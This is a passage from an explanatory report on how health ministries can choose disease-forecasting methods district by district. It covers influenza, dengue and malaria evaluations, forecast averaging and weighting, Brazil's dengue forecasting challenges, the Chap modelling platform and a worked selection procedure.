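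The leaders changed again in 2023–24. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models, all but UMass-flusion, which was not among the ten above. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists CDC's top five for 2022–23 and 2023–24. MOBS-GLEAM, the FluSight ensemble and one other model are on both lists, but CMU-TimeSeries and PSI-DICE are only on the first.

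Two analyses of the 2024–25 flu season, the newest in these evaluations, name different best models. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, names PSI-PROF, with an average WIS of 128.6 against 140.8 for the ensemble. It also warns that the standard deviation of a model's scores is larger than their average, so overall scores support few conclusions. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) ranks its own model, InfluPaint, first of 36 by average WIS but 11th by relative WIS. The season before, InfluPaint ranked 24th of 27 by average WIS, so a ministry choosing on those scores would have rejected it. Its developers refined it between the seasons, so its rise wasn't only luck.

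Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons up to 2024–25 in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. No type of model was consistently best, but FluSight's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, significantly so in four seasons.

### Rankings across states

Models' ranks also varied between states. Nagraj, Williams and Turner (2023), in *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons*, followed 11 forecasters through the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. In the first season, one forecaster had the best median score in Kansas and another in North Dakota, but neither did as well elsewhere. In the second, a forecaster did well everywhere except Georgia, South Carolina, North Carolina and Virginia. Those four states are neighbours, so the four poor results could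 reflect one shared epidemic.

Mathis and colleagues found that individual models' relative WIS in single states ranged from 0.32 to 12.35 in 2022–23, while the ensemble's ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. The ensemble matched or beat the baseline in all 52 places that season and in 47 of 52 the season before. None of these evaluations appears to report how often a state's best model in one season was also best there in the next, which would be the most direct test of local differences.

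### Does recent accuracy predict accuracy?

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested whether a model's recent accuracy predicts the accuracy of its next forecasts. They built ensembles that gave more weight to models with a better WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks. They used one set of weights for the national forecast and another for all the states, so this tests whether rankings last over time, not whether they differ between states. The table shows the WIS of four weighted medians divided by that of FluSight's unweighted median.

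| Weighted median | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, six weeks of scores | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| National, two weeks of scores | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| States, six weeks of scores | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| States, two weeks of scores | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

An analyst who had picked the six-week version for national forecasts after two seasons would have lost to the unweighted median in the third. The two-week version did the opposite. For the states, the two-week version won every season, which suggests that recent accuracy carries some information about future accuracy. But the gain was only 3–4% in the last two seasons, and the two-week version was chosen as the best of several after the results were known. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may be the better choice until one weighted version wins more consistently.

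They also cite the US COVID-19 hub, where weighting by past accuracy worked well for forecasts of deaths, for which the models' skill was stable, and less well for cases, for which it varied from week to week. According to Delphi, no single model beat the hub's ensemble in the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. The ensemble's average WIS was 35.2, and the next best was 37.8.

Which method looks best depends partly on the stage of the epidemic at which it is tested. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) describes a model entered in FluSight for 2024–25 that forecast well early and late in the season but greatly overestimated the peak. Over the whole season it did worse than the baseline, but it would have looked like a good choice in a test that ended before the peak.

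### Real differences that a short test misses

Finding no significant difference between methods, as in the many ties in Thailand, doesn't show that they are equally accurate. Suppose Method A's true average error in a district is 18 cases and Method B's is 20, with the same noise as in the earlier example and the two methods' errors correlated at 0.8. Over 24 months, B would have the lower average error about 15% of the time, and a test at the 5% level would detect A's advantage only about 18% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 177 months of data, or nearly 15 years, and longer if errors in neighbouring months are related.

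Differences between methods are easier to detect across all the districts together. Suppose A is better by this margin in about half of 25 independent districts and B is better by the same margin in the rest. About 19 districts would have the same best method from one 24-month period to the next, compared with 12.5 expected by chance. The repeat test would find this significant roughly 70% of the time, although most districts would show no significant difference individually.

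Evidence also suggests that past accuracy can identify better models. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* describes an ensemble of 21 models with weights based on earlier seasons. In 2017–18, a severe season, it beat each of its components on average, as well as CDC's simple average of all submitted models. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* found that models' accuracy depended on how fast infection was spreading, and that an ensemble using this information outperformed ordinary ones. Its artificial outbreaks began in populations without immunity, so the result may not hold for seasonal diseases such as malaria.

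Choosing a method for each district may reduce error only slightly, even where local differences are real. In the example with A better in half the districts, 24 months of scores identify the better method 85% of the time. The chosen methods would then have an average error of about 18.3 cases on later data, about 4% less than the 19 cases from using either method everywhere.

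## Choosing a method for each district

A ministry can choose its forecasting methods in five main ways, which need different amounts of past data and go wrong in different circumstances.

| Way of choosing | What the analyst does | Data needed | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default everywhere | Runs the same procedure in every district and lets the software fit each district's coefficients | Enough years to fit the model in the district with the shortest record | Some districts' series don't suit the method, and a national average error hides them |
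| Per-district selection | Runs several methods in a rolling-origin test and keeps the one with the lowest error in each district | Training years plus at least two seasons of test forecasts | The winner was lucky, and its luck ends |
| Averaging | Runs several methods and averages their forecasts | None for equal weights, test forecasts for unequal ones | All the methods miss in the same direction |
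| One pooled model | Divides each series by its own average and trains one model on all of them | Many districts that count cases in the same way | A faulty update spoils every district's forecast at once |
| A rule based on features of the series | Finds the best method for many series, trains a classifier to predict it from traits such as seasonal strength, and applies the classifier to each district | Hundreds of series with test forecasts | The traits that mattered in the training series don't matter in the new ones |

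These approaches overlap. The default can be an average, as in the Mekong Delta, and a pooled model can be one candidate in a district-by-district test. The Thai mosaic was a per-district selection based on only the previous three months.

### When an average beats both methods

Suppose one method forecasts 120 cases for a district, another forecasts 90, and the district then reports 100. The errors are +20 and −10. The average of the two forecasts is 105, and its error of +5 is smaller in size than either.

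If the second method had forecast 110, the errors would have been +20 and +10 and the average would have missed by +15, which is worse than the better method's +10. An average beats both methods when their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. It never misses by more than the average size of the two errors, which is useful to a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which method will do better. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) traces the argument back to Bates and Granger in 1969, and gives protection against relying on a single wrong model as a reason for combining forecasts.

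Models to be averaged should make different mistakes. After a sudden jump in cases, an ARIMA model tends to forecast a further rise while exponential smoothing lags behind, so one forecast is often too high and the other too low. Three variants of SARIMA will usually err in the same direction. In Bangladesh, five of the ten models forecast almost no dengue during the 2023 outbreak, so the average of those five would also have been close to zero.

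Combining ranges takes more care than combining single numbers. If one method's 80% range is 80 to 120 cases and another's is 180 to 220, averaging the end points gives 130 to 170, which lies outside both. A linear pool instead averages the probabilities that the methods give to each outcome. If both forecasts follow bell curves, its 80% range is about 87 to 213. This wider range is safer when the methods disagree about the level of cases.

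*Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* is the largest test of averaging on dengue, covering 187 provinces or similar areas, mostly in Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. The ensembles had the lowest average percentage errors, 38.5% one month ahead and 62.7% three months ahead. The best single model, a regression on recent counts from all of a country's provinces, had errors of 40% and 64%. Averaging was only slightly more accurate than using one good model everywhere.

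The same researchers also made forecasts in real time in 2022 and 2023, using the incomplete counts available at each date. They counted how often each method was among the three most accurate. The count was 3,318 for a weighted average, 2,989 for the multi-province regression, and 2,310 for a rule like the Thai mosaic.

### Equal weights and short records

Giving the better method more weight should help, and with enough data it does. For two methods whose errors have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the best weight for Method A is

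$$w = \frac{\sigma_B^2-\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

Suppose the forecast errors of methods A and B have standard deviations of 18 and 22 cases and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight for A in a combined forecast is then 0.69. But the analyst has to estimate that weight from past errors, and an estimate based on 12 months of errors would typically fall between about 0.4 and 1.

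| Forecast | RMSE on later months |
|---|---|
| Method A alone | 18.0 |
| Method B alone | 22.0 |
| Equal weights | 17.3 |
| Weight estimated from 12 months | 17.7 |
| Weight estimated from 24 months | 17.3 |
| Weight estimated from 60 months | 17.0 |
| Best possible weight | 16.9 |

The estimated weight matches equal weights after about 20 months of scores, and after five years it improves the forecast by less than 2%. These figures assume that errors in different months are unrelated, so real districts would need longer.

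The problem gets worse with more methods because each one adds a weight to estimate. With ten methods and 24 months of errors, estimating the weights without restrictions would give an RMSE about 28% above that of the best possible weights. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) explains that this is why studies of forecast combination normally use equal weights as the benchmark.

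Moving the estimated weights partway towards equal weights is a reasonable compromise. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) found this useful in a simulation. The Mozambican ensemble's weights, which were based on recent scores, had a similar effect because a poor model kept some influence.

Equal weights fail if one method is very inaccurate. For example, forecasts of 100, 110 and 5,000 cases have an average of 1,737 but a median of 110. A ministry that combines three or more methods can therefore protect itself by taking the median. It can also drop any method that is less accurate than a seasonal baseline in most districts.

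### Weights by horizon in Ontario

Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, combined ARIMA, a random forest and XGBoost using weights that depend on the forecast horizon. Their data were 190 weekly COVID-19 counts from Ontario, Canada, from January 2020 to October 2023. They forecast one to six weeks ahead in a rolling-origin test, and looked separately at the first four weeks after selected peaks and troughs.

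ARIMA adapted faster than the tree methods after a turning point, and its error fell quickly once it had a few weeks of data from the new direction. The tree methods' errors grew less as the horizon lengthened. Zou and colleagues therefore estimated separate weights for each combination of horizon and weeks since the turning point. The weighted average had the lowest error at every horizon they plotted, and after turning points it was among the best methods, though not always the best.

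The evidence for these detailed weights is thin. The method has 48 free weights, two for each combination of six horizons and four stages, all estimated from a single series of 190 weeks. Zou and colleagues have not yet compared their method with a plain average, which would show whether the weights were worth estimating. If they scored the method on the same forecasts that set its weights, some of its lead was guaranteed. They also rescaled the errors so that the best result in each period scored 0 and the worst 1, so the scores don't show how many cases the differences amount to. Because the Ontario data were one province-wide series, the study provides no evidence on whether weights should differ between districts.

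For forecasts two weeks ahead at the end of the study, ARIMA and XGBoost both did best when trained only on data from March 2022 onwards, and adding earlier data hurt XGBoost most. Testing rules, vaccination and the virus had all changed since 2020. Dropping old years is harder to justify in a malaria district, because it also removes examples of the seasonal pattern, and a separate seasonal model needs at least four or five of them. The safest course is to compare two or three training periods of different lengths in the rolling test.

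### Brazil's 27 states

The most direct evidence comparing averaged forecasts with single models across a whole country comes from Brazil. Kempfert, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *Time Series Methods and Ensemble Models to Nowcast Dengue*, fitted six models separately in each of the 27 states. They trained the models on data from 2010 to 2014 and tested them on 2015 and 2016. The models were SARIMA, two SARIMA models with outside data (weather, satellite images and Google searches), a regression on several series at once, and two models that split the series into trend, season and remainder. Dengue reports in Brazil can arrive two weeks late, so the models estimated the current week's count from older counts (nowcasting).

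The best model varied by state, which they took as support for modelling each state separately. They also combined the six models, using either a trimmed mean, which drops extreme forecasts before averaging, or a mean weighted by each model's past error.

One of the two averages had the lowest relative error in 15 states, and a single model had the lowest in the other 12. If all eight methods had been equally good, the two averages would have had the lowest error in about seven states. Neither average was the worst method in any state on any of the five measures. The trimmed mean's largest error in any state was 16% to 35% smaller than each single model's.

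The averages protected against bad results more than they improved typical ones. In the median state, the trimmed mean had an MAE of 110 cases, while the two SARIMA models with outside data had MAEs of 104 and 105. Weighting made almost no difference to the two averages, which had mean MAEs of 291.0 and 291.6 cases.

Four years later, Infodengue, a dengue early-warning project that works with Brazil's health ministry, and Mosqlimate, a related project on climate and mosquito-borne disease, set a harder task. They asked research teams for weekly forecasts of a whole dengue season, from October to the following October, using data that ended in June. The first forecast week was 16 weeks after the data ended, and the last was about 67 weeks after. According to Mosqlimate's *Dengue Forecast Ensemble*, teams had to cover at least Amazonas, Ceará, Goiás, Minas Gerais and Paraná, one state from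 each region, and the test seasons were 2022–23 and 2023–24.

*A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases* tested a single model in all 118 of Brazil's health districts. In 2022–23, the country had 1.44 million cases, slightly above the forecast's 75th percentile of 1.41 million. The next season was unlike anything in the training data. The model gave a 90% chance that the 2023–24 total would stay below about 2.2 million, but Brazil had 6.45 million cases.

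*Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control*, the paper on the challenge, reports that no model was consistently best across years and states, especially in 2024. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* reports that the centre's entry, which uses temperature, rainfall and drought data, was among the best in the 2024 epidemic. The centre is describing its own model, but the result is plausible because a model that learns only from past seasons is unlikely to forecast a record one.

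The organisers first combined the entries by stacking, which fits a regression that predicts the observed count from the models' forecasts. They did this once with a season like 2023 and once with a season like 2024. *Forecasting Arbovirus Diseases* (Coelho, 2024) gives the resulting forecasts for 2025, in cases per 100,000 people over the season.

| State | Forecast from a 2023-like season | Forecast from a 2024-like season | Reported in 2024 |
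|---|---|---|---|
| Paraná | 5,111 | 17,374 | 5,872 |
| São Paulo | 1,646 | 5,421 | 4,726 |
| Minas Gerais | 1,519 | 6,478 | 8,552 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 553 | 3,315 | 1,941 |
| Federal District | 877 | 892 | 10,400 |
| Ceará | 186 | 186 | 153 |

In Paraná, Minas Gerais, São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, the second forecast was more than three times the first. The second forecast for Paraná implies that more than one resident in six would become a reported case. In the other 23 states, the two forecasts differed by less than a factor of two. Weights learned from one season can thus produce very different forecasts from weights learned from the next, so the problem of short records also occurs on a national scale.

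The organisers later dropped stacking, partly because it could not produce ranges. For the second challenge they took the median of the models' percentiles, which weights every model equally. That challenge attracted 15 teams and 19 models and added 2024–25 as a third test season (Coelho, 2025, *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025*). Fifteen models qualified, including a SARIMA model with outside predictors and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt.

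This time the organisers ranked the models on the first two seasons, combined the top five and scored the combination on the third. Coelho reports that the combination was 12% more accurate on average than the best model and more consistent across states. That is a larger gain than in the 187-province study, perhaps because forecasts for a whole season ahead differ more from each other. The slides do not compare the combination with a single model chosen separately for each state, so the value of choosing by state remains untested there.

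Ganem, Araújo and colleagues (2026) report in *Modelagem preditiva colaborativa para a previsão da dengue no Brasil* that the health ministry has used the combined forecasts in two seasons, and that these forecasts had narrower ranges and better scores than the single models.

### Predicting the best method from the series

A rule that could pick the best method from a district's series would remove the need to run every method in every district. Talkhi, Akhavan Fatemi and colleagues built such a rule for choosing between ARIMA and TBATS (*Using meta-learning to recommend an appropriate time-series forecasting model*, 2024). TBATS is an extended form of exponential smoothing that represents the season with sine waves and models leftover errors with ARMA terms, which are ARIMA terms without the differencing.

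They took 400 series of daily COVID-19 cases, deaths and recoveries from 187 countries. They fitted both methods to the first 80% of the days in each series and labelled it with the method that better forecast the remaining days. They then calculated 30 features of each series, such as its mean, the strength of its trend and how often it crossed its median. They trained a decision tree on 320 of the series to predict the label from these features. On the other 80, its predictions were correct for 66 (82.5%).

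TBATS was the best method for 50 of those 80 series, so a rule that always recommended it would have been right 62.5% of the time. The tree's accuracy was 20 percentage points higher. This comparison slightly favors the simple rule, because TBATS was best in only about half of the training series.

The benefit to a ministry is less clear. Suppose the better method has an average error of 18 cases and the worse one 20. Following the tree would give an average error of 18.35, compared with 18.75 for always using TBATS, a reduction of about 2%. Talkhi and colleagues report how often the tree was right, but not the forecast errors that would result from following it.

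The test was also easier than the problem a ministry faces. All the series came from the same pandemic, and a country's cases could be in the training set while its deaths were in the test set. The tree has 18 rules with very specific thresholds, and there is no reason to expect a threshold learned from daily COVID-19 deaths to hold for monthly malaria counts. A country with 30 districts has far too few series to train its own tree. It could add series from neighbouring countries, as long as it tested the tree on whole countries left out of training.

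Later work gives little reason for optimism about choosing a method automatically. In EpiGuard, selecting one for each series gave little or no improvement over using a single good pretrained model.

### The case for a default and the case for local choice

A default method is easier to maintain than several methods. If 30 districts use five methods, staff have five sets of software to update, and forecasts can fail in more ways. A small health information unit is more likely to catch a fault, such as the lost climate data in Mozambique, in one procedure it understands well than in five.

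Forecasts are also easier to compare across districts when they all come from one method. Suppose two districts report the same sudden jump in cases, but one uses ARIMA and the other uses exponential smoothing. A map of next month's hotspots would show a difference between them that came only from the choice of method, and a national store might send them different amounts of medicine.

A default method also suits districts with little data. A district with three years of records has too few to set some aside for comparing methods, but it can immediately use a default chosen from forecast errors in other districts.

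The best argument for choosing a method for each district is that some differences between methods are too large to ignore, such as the effect of a seasonal component in Anuradhapura or SARIMA's lead in four Bangladeshi districts. In Brazil, Kempfert and colleagues also tried each source of outside data separately. In that comparison, a simple trend-and-season model that used only past dengue counts was best in Acre, Roraima and Amapá, the three states with the fewest people, but in only one of the other 24 states.

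Those three states suggest choosing by group. If a ministry divides 30 districts into a strongly seasonal group, a weakly seasonal group and a group with very few cases, it makes three choices instead of 30, with about ten times as much data for each. The groups should be based on something the staff knew before the test, such as rainfall or case numbers, because grouping districts by their test errors would let chance affect the choice again. Choosing by group also keeps the number of methods small enough to maintain.

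### Testing models on a ministry's own data with Chap

Until recently, comparing several models took a programmer and months of work. According to DHIS2, custom tools in Mozambique and Laos made it hard to test more than one model or to connect the forecasts to the national health information system. In response, it created Chap, an open-source modelling platform that works with DHIS2. DHIS2 says Chap can handle any disease, with or without climate data, and is still under development and open for testing.

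Staff can use Chap through an app inside DHIS2, where they choose a model, a past period, the districts and the input data. *Evaluate and predict in the Modelling App* explains that an evaluation runs the model over that past period and compares its forecasts with what happened. A separate prediction step runs the model on the latest data to forecast the coming months. *Evaluation & prediction* gives a complete example set-up for Laos that a new user can copy. Staff can also do the same work from a script.

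Analysts who prefer the command line can point Chap at a file of their own counts and get a PDF report. CHAP's *Overview of supported models* describes three models:

- an ARIMA model with rainfall and temperature, which Chap fits to each region separately on monthly data, with automatic choice of orders;
- EWARS, a count model that estimates all regions together, with a seasonal pattern, rainfall, temperature and smoothing between neighbours;
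- Epidemiar, a regression with smooth curves that needs weekly cases and daily environmental data.

The first two let a ministry compare a local model with a pooled one on its own districts. The overview describes no exponential smoothing model, boosted trees or seasonal-naive baseline, so the ministry would have to supply those itself. This is possible because the examples load each model from a public code repository.

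The example commands also use only three test splits, enough to check that a model runs but far too few to choose between methods in a single district. A ministry should ask for at least two full seasons of forecasts. DHIS2's recorded walk-through, *Introduction to the Chap Modeling Platform* (January 2026), starts with preparing the data.

### A worked procedure for one country

Suppose a country has 30 districts with eight years of monthly malaria counts, and drug orders take three months to arrive.

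1. **Prepare the counts.** The analyst marks missing reports as missing and saves a dated copy of the database every month from now on, so that later tests can use the data as they stood.
2. **Fix the candidates before any test.** Here they are two baselines (naive and seasonal-naive), seasonal exponential smoothing, SARIMA with automatic orders, boosted trees trained on all 30 districts, and the plain average of the last three.
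3. **Run a rolling test.** The analyst trains every method on years 1 to 4 and forecasts three months ahead for each month of years 5 and 6, refitting each time. This gives 24 forecasts per method in each district, and 720 in the country.
4. **Choose the default.** In each district, the analyst divides each method's MAE by that of the seasonal-naive forecast for the same months, then averages the ratios over the districts. Suppose the plain average of three methods has the lowest result. It becomes the default.
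5. **Look for exceptions district by district.** A district is a candidate for another method only if that method's MAE was at least 10% below the default's in year 5 and again in year 6.
6. **Check the exceptions on year 7.** A district switches only if its alternative also beats the default in a year that played no part in the choice.

The table shows four invented districts. Each ratio is the alternative's MAE divided by the default's.

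| District | Cases a month | Best alternative | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | SARIMA | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | Switch to SARIMA |
| B | 900 | Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.12 | Keep the default |
| C | 150 | Smoothing | 0.70 | 1.15 | not needed | Keep the default |
| D | 4 | Seasonal-naive | 0.97 | 0.95 | not needed | Keep the default |

District C shows why the rule applies to each year separately. Smoothing was better over the two years combined, but the whole gain came from one year. In District D the gain is measurable but too small to matter in practice, at less than a tenth of a case a month. If a baseline had beaten the default by more than 10% in both years in District D, the district should have used the baseline.

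The two-year rule limits switches that come from luck. With the noise from the earlier example of equally good methods and an average error of 20 cases, an alternative no better than the default would look at least 10% better about 23% of the time in a single year and about 5% of the time in both years. With four or five alternatives per district, one might still pass by luck in several of the 30 districts, and the check on year 7 would remove about half of those switches.

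The rule misses some real gains. An alternative that is truly 20% better would pass the two-year test about 59% of the time, and one that is truly 10% better would pass only about 25% of the time. A ministry with more staff could accept a lower threshold. Mistakenly switching between two equally good methods does not reduce accuracy and only adds upkeep.

After year 7, the analyst keeps running the default alongside the chosen method in every district that has switched. At the end of each season, the analyst adds the new errors to the record, and a district goes back to the default if its own method has done worse for two seasons in a row, or much worse in one. The analyst also repeats the national comparison of the default with the other methods, since a new default must also perform well on later data. If a district changes how it tests for malaria or which clinics report, its old scores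 no longer apply, and it returns to the default until it has two new seasons of scores.
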